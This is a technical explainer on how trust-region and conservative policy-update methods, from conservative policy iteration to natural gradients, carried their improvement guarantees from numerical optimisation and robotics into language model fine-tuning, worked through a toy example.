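# From conservative policy iteration to language model fine-tuning: how trust-region methods moved, and what became of their guarantees

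## Background: rewards, policies and limited steps

Trust-region, mirror-descent and proximal methods are optimisation techniques that limit how far a system may change in a single update. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from trial and reward, they limit changes to its policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. They do this because the data for each update come from the old policy, and become less reliable for evaluating the new policy the more the two differ.

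The methods began in numerical optimisation. Researchers in reinforcement learning and robotics later adapted them to policies, in several cases with a proof that an update of limited size cannot lower the expected reward. The methods are now also used to fine-tune language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the optimisation tools of language model training to control theory, where success usually has a clear definition, and warn that assumptions from the older setting can become blind spots in the new one. Some of those assumptions are mathematical conditions that the proofs require.

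### States, actions and advantages

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each action, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy controls the heater but not how fast the room then warms, which depends on physics.

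The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the discount acts as a soft horizon of about a hundred decisions. Many of the early theorems contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Language model training usually sets $\gamma = 1$, as both Lambert and *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) note. This makes the factor infinite, so a bound for text has to use the number of tokens instead.

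Most of the theory uses two expected returns and the difference between them. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when policy $\pi$ chooses every action. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses the rest. The advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is how much better it is to take action $a$ first than to follow $\pi$ from the start.

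A toy language model must direct a visitor to the station in exactly two words, using a vocabulary of "left", "right" and "straight". Any answer that starts with "left" reaches the station by a detour and scores 0.5. "Right left" is a short cut and scores 1. Every other answer scores 0. If the first word is "right", the policy produces "left" next 80 per cent of the time and each of the other two words 10 per cent of the time.

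| First word | Probability | Expected score afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.29 |
| straight | 0.1 | 0 | −0.51 |

The value of the prompt is $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.51$, and subtracting it from the third column gives the fourth. If the first word is "right", the value is then 0.8, so "left" has an advantage of +0.2 and the other two words each have −0.8.

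### One answer as many decisions, or as one

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out text generation as a Markov decision process at the level of tokens. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition simply appends that token. The reward is zero at every step until the model emits its end-of-sequence token, at which point the finished answer receives its score. Unlike the thermostat's room, this environment holds no surprises: *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness sits in the policy. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a product over its tokens,

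$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The alternative is to treat the whole answer as a single action. The problem then becomes a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice per episode, in which the prompt is the context. Lambert describes fine-tuning from human feedback this way: the prompts come from a dataset, the model's answer does not determine the next prompt, and one score covers the entire answer. Both descriptions give the same model the same expected reward. The difference between them is clearer in conversations and tool use, where, as *SeeUPO* (2026) notes, text from outside enters the state between turns. Transitions are then no longer deterministic, and an episode has several steps even if each turn counts as one action.

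For a single answer, the bandit and token views give a trainer different information. Because transitions are deterministic and only the last step is rewarded, the advantages along an answer add up to its score minus the value of the prompt. The answer "right right" scores 0 and the prompt's value is 0.51, so the advantages of its two words, +0.29 and −0.80, add up to −0.51. The bandit view provides only this total, so a trainer who works from it will make both words less likely, although the first was a good choice. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) objects that the bandit framing offers no feedback on the selection of individual tokens. The token view defines a separate advantage for each word, but the reward still arrives at the end. Obtaining the +0.29 therefore requires estimating the value of a half-finished answer, which Han and Hu describe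 as often difficult.

The bandit view helps the theory because changing the policy cannot alter the prompts in the dataset. The difficulty lies instead in the importance ratio, which is the new policy's probability of a sampled action divided by the old policy's. For a whole answer, this is the product of the token ratios. If each token's ratio is 1.05, the product over a hundred tokens is about 130. Han and Hu warn that in long agentic transcripts the product can span several orders of magnitude, with a few samples dominating the estimate.

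### How a good-looking step does harm

In the token view, the ratios stay small, but the distribution of states changes. Suppose an update makes the toy model more likely to write "right", both as the first word and after an opening "right". Such side effects are common in neural networks because the same parameters are used for every prefix. The first-word probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and the probability of the crucial "left" after "right" drops from 0.8 to 0.3.

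Before adopting the update, a trainer with data from the old policy can compute the surrogate objective,

$$L(\pi_{\text{new}}) = \sum_s d_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's state distribution. In the unnormalised form that *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) uses, it is the expected number of visits to each state, which for text is the probability of producing that prefix. The new choice of first word adds 0.18 to the surrogate. The worse second word loses 0.5 whenever the answer opens with "right", but the old policy opened that way only 20 per cent of the time, so the surrogate falls by only 0.10. The predicted gain is therefore 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08.

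The new policy opens with "right" 80 per cent of the time, so the true deduction is 0.40 and the expected score falls from 0.51 to 0.29. Importance ratios do not fix this because, as Han and Hu explain, token-level ratios correct the choice of action at each visited state, but the states still follow the old policy's distribution. The formula would be exact if it used the new policy's state distribution (this is the performance difference lemma), but nobody has samples from that distribution before the update.

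A small enough step in the same direction raises the expected score. If every probability moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from old to new, the surrogate's predicted gain is $0.08\alpha$ and the true gain is $0.08\alpha - 0.3\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the expected score rises to 0.515; beyond $\alpha \approx 0.27$ it is lower than before the step. The predicted gain grows in proportion to the step and the error grows with its square, so a short enough step helps whenever the predicted gain is positive and the advantages are correct. In practice, it is hard to know how short the step must be.

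### Measuring the size of a step

Two measures of distance between probability distributions recur throughout the theory. Total variation distance is half the summed absolute difference, which equals the probability mass that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|.$$

For the two first-word distributions this is $\tfrac12(0.6 + 0.6 + 0) = 0.6$. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

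$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The result is $0.7 \ln 7 + 0.2 \ln \tfrac14 + 0 \approx 1.08$ with the old distribution first and about 0.91 with the new one first. The order matters most when one distribution gives almost no probability to something the other produces often. As that probability approaches zero, the result grows without limit in one order but not in the other.

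Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}.$$

In the example, the total variation distance of 0.6 is below both 0.74 and 0.68, the Pinsker bounds from the two orders of the KL divergence. Proofs tend to need total variation, while KL divergence is easier to estimate and differentiate, so authors prove a bound in total variation and use Pinsker's inequality to restate it in KL divergence. Because of the square root in that inequality, a KL limit that looks very tight can permit a noticeable change in behaviour. The step with $\alpha = 0.1$ moves a tenth as much probability as the original step (0.06), but its KL divergence is about 0.010, roughly a hundredth of the original.

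KL divergence also adds up across tokens, so the divergence between two distributions over whole answers is the sum of their next-token divergences at each prefix, weighted by how often the first distribution produces that prefix. If each of a thousand tokens contributes 0.01, the total is 10. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation between whole answers by about 2.2, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

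### Templates from numerical optimisation

Limited steps are older than their use in reinforcement learning. A trust-region method replaces a difficult function $f$ by a simple model $m_k$ around the current point $x_k$, and minimises the model within a radius $\Delta_k$. It then compares what happened with what the model predicted:

$$\rho_k = \frac{f(x_k) - f(x_k + p_k)}{m_k(0) - m_k(p_k)}, \qquad p_k \approx \arg\min_{\|p\| \le \Delta_k} m_k(p).$$

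In Nocedal and Wright's version, from the textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods*, the algorithm cuts the radius to a quarter if the ratio is below 1/4, and doubles it, up to a cap, if the ratio is above 3/4 and the step reached the boundary. If the ratio is negative, the step has made the function worse and the algorithm discards it. The full update of the toy model would fail, with a ratio of $-0.22/0.08 = -2.75$. The step with $\alpha = 0.1$ would pass, with a ratio of about 0.6, and leave the radius unchanged. The test needs the true value of $f$ at the new point. In numerical optimisation this takes one more function evaluation, but for a policy it takes a new batch of episodes, whose average is noisy.

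Mirror descent puts a penalty where the trust region has a hard boundary. Beck and Teboulle (2003), in *Mirror descent and nonlinear projected subgradient methods for convex optimization*, credit the algorithm to Nemirovski and Yudin and rewrite it in the form now familiar:

$$x_{k+1} = \arg\min_x \left\{ \langle x, f'(x_k) \rangle + \frac{1}{t_k} B(x, x_k) \right\}.$$

The first term is a straight-line approximation to $f$, $t_k$ is the step size, and $B$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent at $x_k$. Setting $B$ to half the squared distance gives ordinary gradient descent. For probabilities, Beck and Teboulle build $B$ from the negative entropy, which makes it the KL divergence. The update then multiplies each probability by $e^{-t_k f'_j}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The exponent changes sign when $f$ is a reward to be maximized. With $t_k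 = 1$ and expected scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0, the toy model's first-word probabilities move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.68, 0.26, 0.06).

This choice suits large vocabularies because the error bound grows slowly with the number of options $n$. Starting from equal probabilities, the best of the first $k$ points is within $L\sqrt{2 \ln n / k}$ of the optimum, where $L$ bounds the slope. For 100,000 tokens, $\ln n$ is only 11.5. But the proof assumes that the function being minimized is convex, which corresponds to a concave reward when maximizing. The expected reward of a policy over several steps need not be concave, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply.

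The proximal point method keeps the penalty but uses $f$ itself in place of the straight line:

$$z_{k+1} = \arg\min_z \left\{ f(z) + \frac{1}{2c_k}\|z - z_k\|^2 \right\}.$$

The proximal point algorithm goes back to Martinet's *Brève communication. Régularisation d'inéquations variationnelles par approximations successives* (1970). Rockafellar (1976), in *Monotone Operators and the Proximal Point Algorithm*, extended the convergence proofs to a much wider class of problems and allowed each minimisation to be approximate, provided the errors over all steps have a finite sum. Rockafellar also gives a counterexample showing that it is not enough for the errors to shrink towards zero.

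An exact proximal step can never make $f$ worse, even if $f$ is not convex, because the step can stay at $z_k$ without penalty. A policy update loses this guarantee when the trainer maximises the surrogate instead of the true expected reward, but a penalty at least as large as the surrogate's error restores it. In the station example, the error is $0.3\alpha^2$. A penalty of that size leads to $\alpha \approx 0.13$ and raises the expected reward by about 0.005, while a penalty of $0.1\alpha^2$ leads to $\alpha = 0.4$ and lowers it by 0.016. Calculating the constant 0.3 required the scores of all nine possible answers. For a real problem, a proof has to bound this constant using quantities available before the update.

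## 2001–2003: conservative policy iteration and the first guarantee

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound of this kind. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share of a new policy into the old one at each update. They judged existing methods by whether some measure of performance improves at every update, how hard it is to check that a particular update improves it, and how good the policy is after a reasonable number of updates. Greedy updates from approximate values failed on the first criterion, while policy gradients met it but did badly on the other two.

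### Greedy updates and plateaus

Classical policy iteration computes the action values of the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest value. With exact values this never makes the policy worse, but with approximate values it can. If the estimated value is wrong by at most $e$ in any state, the new policy's value can be lower than the old policy's by as much as $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, so that they lie between 0 and the maximum reward $R$. With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the bound on the drop is 1.98, which guarantees nothing because values can differ by at most 1.

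Such drops also happen in practice. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) reproduced an earlier result on Tetris in which greedy policy iteration greatly improved the score and then lost most of the gain. Neither Kakade nor the earlier researchers could explain the collapse.

Policy gradient methods move the policy's parameters a little in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. A small enough step along the true gradient always raises the reward, but the trainer has to estimate the direction from samples. Kakade and Langford use an example with two states, $i$ and $j$, to show what can go wrong. In each state the agent can stay or cross to the other. Crossing earns nothing, and staying at $j$ earns twice as much as staying at $i$, so the best policy goes to $j$ and stays there. The initial policy stays at $i$ with probability 0.8 and at $j$ with probability 0.1, so it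 spends about 80 per cent of its time at $i$.

Staying is the better action in both states, and the gradient favours it in both. But the gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and at the start its pull is about eight times as strong at $i$ as at $j$. As staying at $i$ becomes more likely, visits to $j$ become rarer and learning there slows further. In the simulation, the share of time at $j$ fell from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$, while the average reward sat on a plateau at half its optimum. Kakade computed the gradients exactly. An agent that learned from samples would have needed about ten million steps to see $j$ once. (Kakade's own remedy in 2001 was the natural gradient, which robot learning later took up.)

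In a longer example of the same exploration problem, an agent must walk along a chain of 50 states to a goal, and two of its three actions move it backwards. If it picks actions at random, it needs about $10^{15}$ steps to arrive. Until then it estimates the gradient as zero, which is close to the true value but doesn't show how to change the policy. Importance ratios do not help, because they would be exponentially large for a policy that reaches the goal quickly.

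To address the exploration problem, Kakade and Langford assume that the trainer can start episodes from a restart distribution $\mu$ over states, which the trainer chooses and which could, for example, be uniform. This assumption is weaker than having a simulator that can start from any requested state, but much stronger than having only a single unbroken run of experience. The algorithm improves $\eta_\mu(\pi)$, the expected return of policy $\pi$ from starting states drawn from $\mu$, even though the return that ultimately matters is $\eta_D(\pi)$, from the real starting distribution $D$.

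### The performance difference lemma

The proof rests on an identity that nearly all later work in this line uses. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$,

$$\eta_\mu(\tilde\pi) - \eta_\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\tilde\pi,\mu},\; a \sim \tilde\pi}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d_{\tilde\pi,\mu}$ is the distribution of states that $\tilde\pi$ visits when starting from $\mu$, with later visits discounted and the total scaled to 1. The left side is the true gain from replacing $\pi$ with $\tilde\pi$. The right side is the old policy's advantage, averaged over the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes.

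To prove it, let $\tilde\pi$ act from a state $s_0$ and add up the discounted advantages along the way:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A_\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[(1-\gamma)r_t + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)\right] = V_{\tilde\pi}(s_0) - V_\pi(s_0).$$

The rewards add up to $V_{\tilde\pi}(s_0)$. Each $\gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels the next term's $-V_\pi(s_{t+1})$, leaving only $-V_\pi(s_0)$. Averaging over starting states gives the lemma.

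Kakade's 2003 thesis, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more intuitive interpretation. If an agent deviates from $\pi$ for one action and then follows $\pi$ again, its expected return changes by the advantage of that action. Switching permanently to $\tilde\pi$ means deviating at every step, so the total change is the sum of these advantages over the states that $\tilde\pi$ reaches.

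Replacing $\tilde\pi$ with an optimal policy $\pi^*$ shows that the distance from the optimum depends on the advantages in the states that $\pi^*$ visits, but the data come from the states that $\pi$ visits. Taking a small step does not remove this mismatch. Kakade compares it to supervised learning in which the test examples come from a different distribution than the training examples.

### How much to mix in

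The update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a \mid s).$$

At every decision the new policy acts like $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and like the old policy otherwise. The candidate $\pi'$ comes from a greedy policy chooser, a procedure that looks for a policy with a large policy advantage

$$\mathbb{A} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi,\mu},\; a \sim \pi'}\left[A_\pi(s,a)\right].$$

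Apart from its scale, this is the surrogate objective for a complete switch to $\pi'$. Kakade and Langford's theorem bounds the true gain from below:

$$\eta_\mu(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta_\mu(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

$A_{\max}$ is the largest expected advantage of $\pi'$, positive or negative, in any single state.

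The proof uses the probability that the new policy has already deviated from the old one. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$, it has followed the old policy at every step before time $t$. Its state at time $t$ then has the same distribution as under the old policy, and the surrogate is correct. With the remaining probability, $1-(1-\alpha)^t$, it has taken at least one action from $\pi'$ and could be in any state. The expected advantage of $\pi'$ might then differ from the predicted one by up to $2A_{\max}$. This difference matters only if the policy also follows $\pi'$ at time $t$, which happens with probability $\alpha$. Error therefore requires two deviations, one to reach an unfamiliar state and another to act badly there, so for small $\alpha$ it grows with $\alpha^2$. Summing the discounted errors over time gives the penalty in the theorem.

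The station example shows how conservative the result is. There are only two words and no discounting, so the penalty applies only to the second word and is at most $2\alpha^2 A_{\max}$. The worst expected advantage is −0.5, after the opening "right", so the penalty is $\alpha^2$, whereas the true error was $0.3\alpha^2$. A trainer who maximises $0.08\alpha - \alpha^2$ would choose $\alpha = 0.04$ and gain about 0.0027. That is roughly half the gain from the best step, but the trainer would not need to know the scores of all nine answers.

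For a step size that needs even less information, Kakade and Langford replace $A_{\max}$ by its largest possible value, $R$, and maximise the resulting bound:

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}, \qquad \text{guaranteed gain} = \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R}.$$

With a maximum reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a policy advantage of 0.1, the mixing weight is $0.01 \times 0.1 / 4 = 0.00025$ and the guaranteed gain is $0.01/8 = 0.00125$. The new policy would act like $\pi'$ in one decision out of 4,000 on average. After a hundred updates of this size, the original policy would still choose more than 97 per cent of the actions.

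A better proof of the theorem could not remove all of this caution, because in the thesis Kakade constructs a case where the bound holds with equality for every $\alpha$ and every $\gamma$. In the first state, staying gives a reward of ½ and moving to the second state gives 1, but there is no way back. In the second state, one action gives ½ and the other gives 0. The old policy always receives ½, while $\pi'$ receives 1 for moving and 0 from then on. With $\gamma = 0.99$, any mixing weight above about 0.01 makes the policy worse, and the best weight is about 0.004. The simplified formula gives 0.0000125, which is several hundred times smaller, because it uses the worst-case value of 1 for the largest advantage, a measurable quantity that is only 0.005 in this example.

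At the other extreme, the bound can never guarantee improvement from a complete switch ($\alpha = 1$) when $\gamma$ exceeds ½, because $A_{\max}$ is at least as large as the average $\mathbb{A}$ and the penalty therefore always outweighs the gain. The lemma does show that an exactly greedy policy improves on the old one, since its expected advantage is zero or more in every state, whichever states it visits.

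### The stopping test

Since even a short step helps only if the policy advantage is positive, the full algorithm measures that advantage before each update, on new episodes. It works as follows, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the greedy policy chooser:

1. Obtain a candidate $\pi'$ whose policy advantage is within $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible.
2. Run enough episodes of the current policy, from restarts in $\mu$, to estimate the candidate's policy advantage to within $\varepsilon/3$.
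3. If the estimate is below $2\varepsilon/3$, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise subtract $\varepsilon/3$ from the estimate, use the result to set the step size, make the update and start again.

If an estimate passes the test, the true policy advantage is at least $\varepsilon/3$. By the formula above, each update then raises the expected return by at least $(\varepsilon/3)^2/8R = \varepsilon^2/72R$. Since the expected return cannot exceed $R$, at most $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ such updates are possible. This yields the main theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for a $\delta$ the trainer chooses, the algorithm improves $\eta_\mu$ at every update and stops within $72R^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls to the greedy policy chooser. It returns a policy over which no other policy has a policy advantage of $2\varepsilon$ or more. For $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 7,200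 calls.

Numerical trust-region methods test a trial step by comparing the predicted change with the actual change. Kakade and Langford measure only the predicted change, and rely on the theorem to limit how far the actual change can fall short of it. If a trainer keeps the small step but drops the measurement, the candidate policy may look good only because of errors in the value estimates, and the theorem then doesn't rule out a long series of small losses.

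The measurement requires many samples. For each one, the algorithm follows the current policy to a randomly chosen stopping time, tries an action drawn uniformly from all available actions, and continues the episode to measure the return. The number of samples grows with $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and, in this version, with the square of the number of actions. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, that square is ten billion. Drawing actions from the two policies instead would avoid this factor.

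### Coverage

When the algorithm stops, no policy has a large advantage on average over the states that the current policy visits. Large improvements may remain in states it rarely visits. Suppose the model in the station example always opens with "left", which scores 0.5, and would always follow "right" with "straight", which scores 0. Changing only the opening to "right" would then lower the score. Following "right" with "left" would score 1, but the policy never opens with "right", so this correction has zero weight in the policy advantage. The algorithm would therefore stop at 0.5. If half of the episodes restarted from the prefix "right", the policy advantage would include the gain from correcting the second word.

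The coverage term expresses this as a ratio of state distributions. If the largest available policy advantage is below $2\varepsilon$, then

$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{d_{\pi,\mu}}\right\|_\infty \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left\|\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty.$$

The double bars denote the largest value of the ratio over all states. By the performance difference lemma, the gap on the left is an average of advantages over the optimal policy's states. Each state's weight in that average is at most the stated ratio times its weight in the average that the algorithm has made small, which gives the first inequality. The second follows because at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of all discounted visits come from $\mu$. If the optimal policy visits a state that $\mu$ leaves out, the last ratio is infinite.

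Monotonic improvement can still end in a poor policy, and the coverage term determines how poor. A smaller $\varepsilon$ tightens the bound on the final gap but raises the limit on the number of updates. The coverage ratio is at least 1, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the first bound is at least $200\varepsilon$. For this bound to be smaller than the whole range of values, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.005, and at 0.005 the theorem already allows up to 2.9 million calls.

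Kakade and Langford acknowledged the mismatch between $\mu$ and $D$. They asked whether an update can improve the return from both at once, and answered that in general it cannot. A page on Langford's website, *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, later summarised the result as a reduction of reinforcement learning to regression "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Such an oracle is hard to obtain because it requires knowing roughly which states a good policy would visit.

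### The seven conditions

The complete guarantee depends on the following conditions, which combine properties of the problem with things the algorithm must do.

1. Known reward: the algorithm learns from the same reward that defines good performance, and this reward lies between 0 and a known maximum.
2. Discounting: the discount factor is below 1, which keeps every factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ finite.
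3. Restart distribution: the trainer can start episodes from states drawn from $\mu$, and improvement means a higher expected return from those states.
4. Accurate advantage estimates: the greedy policy chooser comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy advantage, and the trainer can measure a candidate's policy advantage to within $\varepsilon/3$.
5. Mixture policies: the new policy is an exact mixture of the old one and the candidate, with the same weight in every state. The proof uses this to count deviations, and it took until 2015 to extend the bound to general policies.
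6. A measured stopping test: an update goes ahead only after new episodes from the current policy show a sufficient policy advantage.
7. Coverage: $\mu$ gives enough weight to the states that an optimal policy visits.

The first six give improvement at every update and a limit on the number of updates. A useful limit on the distance from the optimum also requires the seventh.

The chooser can meet the fourth condition by using regression, with an error that is small only on average over the states that the current policy visits, whereas greedy policy iteration needs a small error in every state. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) notes that a trainer can estimate values at visited states by running episodes from them, and can control the accuracy through the number of runs. It also notes that large evaluation errors can prevent improvement, both in conservative policy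 iteration and in its own method.

### What later analysis added

Scherrer (2013), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, compared this coverage term with the corresponding constants for other approximate methods. Those constants measure how strongly any sequence of policies could concentrate the agent in a few states, and for some problems they are infinite whatever distribution the trainer chooses. The term in conservative policy iteration involves only the optimal policy, so it can always be made finite, for example by setting $\mu$ to that policy's own state distribution. Scherrer considers it reasonable to expect a domain expert to supply an approximation of that distribution.

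The better guarantee takes longer to obtain. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, calculated that conservative policy iteration may need a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, while plain approximate policy iteration needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing the error tenfold therefore multiplies the first number by a hundred but only adds a constant to the second. Conservative policy iteration also uses more memory as it runs, because its mixture contains every candidate it has accepted. On a problem with 100 states, the original algorithm ran for several million iterations before it stopped, and Scherrer excluded it from the main experiments.

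In its place, Scherrer tested two faster variants on about 800 randomly generated problems. One searched for a good mixing weight at each update, and the other always used 0.1. Both clearly outperformed plain approximate policy iteration, which was also the most erratic method. The search variant usually settled in fewer than ten iterations. But a fixed weight of 0.1 is far above what the theorem typically permits. Scherrer's proof for the fixed-weight variant uses one of the weaker constants and does not show that every update is an improvement, as the original guarantee did. Scherrer wrote in 2013 that a small enough fixed weight should restore this property, but acknowledged not having formalised the claim.

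A guarantee of about this quality is also possible without conservative steps. Policy search by dynamic programming, which Bagnell and colleagues introduced in 2003, learns a separate policy for each time step. In Scherrer's version for unlimited horizons, each iteration adds a policy for one more initial step and leaves the later policies unchanged. Its guarantee is almost as good, it needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations, and it gave the most consistent results in the experiments. The differences between methods were largest when transitions were deterministic, as they are when a language model writes a single answer.

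*Policy Search* (2013) proved a very similar global guarantee for any method that finds an approximate local optimum of the expected return from the restart distribution. At such an optimum, mixing in another policy would bring almost no gain, which is a stronger condition than a near-zero gradient in the parameters of a neural network. On this analysis, the quality of the final policy depends on reaching such an optimum and on the restart distribution having good coverage, and small steps are one way to reach the optimum.

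Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, argue that the theory of conservative updates needs accurate values for essentially every state and action, which function approximators such as neural networks do not provide. This overstates what Kakade and Langford's theorem requires, since the values need to be accurate only on average over visited states. The objection does apply to an algorithm that takes its advantages from a fitted value function and never checks them against new episodes.

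Their solution is to use value estimates that never exceed the true values. To ensure this, they accept an estimate only if, for every state and action, the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step is at least as large as the estimate itself. Among the acceptable estimates that are nowhere lower than the previous one, the algorithm picks the one farthest from it and then mixes in the corresponding greedy policy. A version of the performance difference lemma gives a lower bound on the new policy's return relative to this estimate.

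Eshwar and colleagues state explicitly that the resulting guarantee is weaker than the one from 2002. Each update improves on the estimate of the old policy's return, but not necessarily on its true return. If the estimate is 0.4 and the true return is 0.6, an update that lowers the return to 0.5 can be consistent with the theorem. The estimate never falls, and it acts as a floor for the true return. They also prove that the gap to the optimum shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ updates, until it reaches a level set by the approximation error. This result requires a coverage condition, which is that every policy along the way visits everything the optimal policy visits with at least some minimum frequency. Learning may stall if the function approximator can't represent a higher acceptable estimate, which they regard as the tradeoff for preventing harmful updates.

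Eshwar and colleagues tested the cautious estimates with and without conservative steps on two small problems, stock control and a chain of 50 states. Full greedy steps did better on average on both problems, as long as they used the cautious estimates. The original conservative policy iteration tracked the true values closely but learned very slowly on the chain. With neural networks, they could enforce the condition on the estimates only through a penalty during training, and the estimates sometimes rose above the observed returns early on.

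## 2003–2014: robot learning limits how far a policy may move

Conservative policy iteration has to store every candidate policy it accepts, which is awkward for a robot whose controller is a single set of adjustable parameters. Researchers in robot learning instead limited the KL divergence between the robot's behaviour before and after an update. Their methods worked on physical tasks, but the researchers proved much less about these methods than Kakade and Langford had proved about policy mixtures.

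### Measuring a step by its effect

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the parameters move, so its effect depends on the parameters' units. Suppose one parameter is the target angle of a joint, and an engineer switches from radians to degrees. The parameter's value becomes about 57 times larger and its gradient about 57 times smaller, so the same step size now moves the joint about 3,300 times less.

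The natural policy gradient, which Kakade adapted in 2001 from earlier work by Amari, measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities. It uses the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi,\; a \sim \pi}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)^\top\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $d_\pi$ for the current policy's state distribution. If $g$ is the ordinary gradient of the expected reward, the natural gradient is $F^{-1}g$. Parameters with a strong effect on behaviour move less and parameters with a weak effect move more. On a simple control problem, the natural gradient reached a given score about a thousand times sooner than the ordinary one.

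The natural gradient also removed the plateau in the two-state example. The rarely visited state $j$ contributes little to the gradient but equally little to $F$, so the two effects cancel. The time to reach the best policy fell by a factor of ten million. But an agent that learns from samples would still have to visit $j$ to find out what to do there. On Tetris, the natural gradient improved more slowly than greedy policy iteration but kept its gains.

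For a policy with a separate parameter for every action in every state, a natural gradient step of size $\alpha$ multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\alpha A(s,a)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. As $\alpha$ grows, all the probability moves to the action with the highest advantage, which is the greedy update. Kakade proved this limit for a broader family of policies. He also noted that a line search guarantees improvement by trying several step lengths and keeping one that raises the reward. On a robot, each length tried requires a new batch of episodes, and Kakade gave no formula for a safe length.

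### From parameters to paths

Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a natural metric from the probability distribution over the paths that a controller produces. A path is the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode. Its probability is a product of action probabilities, which depend on the policy, and transition probabilities, which do not. In the ratio between two policies the transition probabilities cancel, so the KL divergence between path distributions is

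$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta'}) = \mathbb{E}_{P_\theta} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \approx \tfrac12\, \Delta^\top F_{\text{path}}\, \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \theta' - \theta.$$

For long runs, $F_{\text{path}}$ is Kakade's matrix multiplied by the number of steps. Kakade had suspected that weighting states by how often the policy visits them was a flaw, because it seemed to make the metric depend on the choice of parameters. This weighting follows from defining the metric on the path distribution.

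The natural gradient is therefore the direction with the largest predicted gain for a given small KL divergence between the old and new path distributions. Estimating that divergence requires no model of the robot's physics. But the quadratic formula for the divergence is accurate only for small $\Delta$, and the predicted gain is a linear extrapolation.

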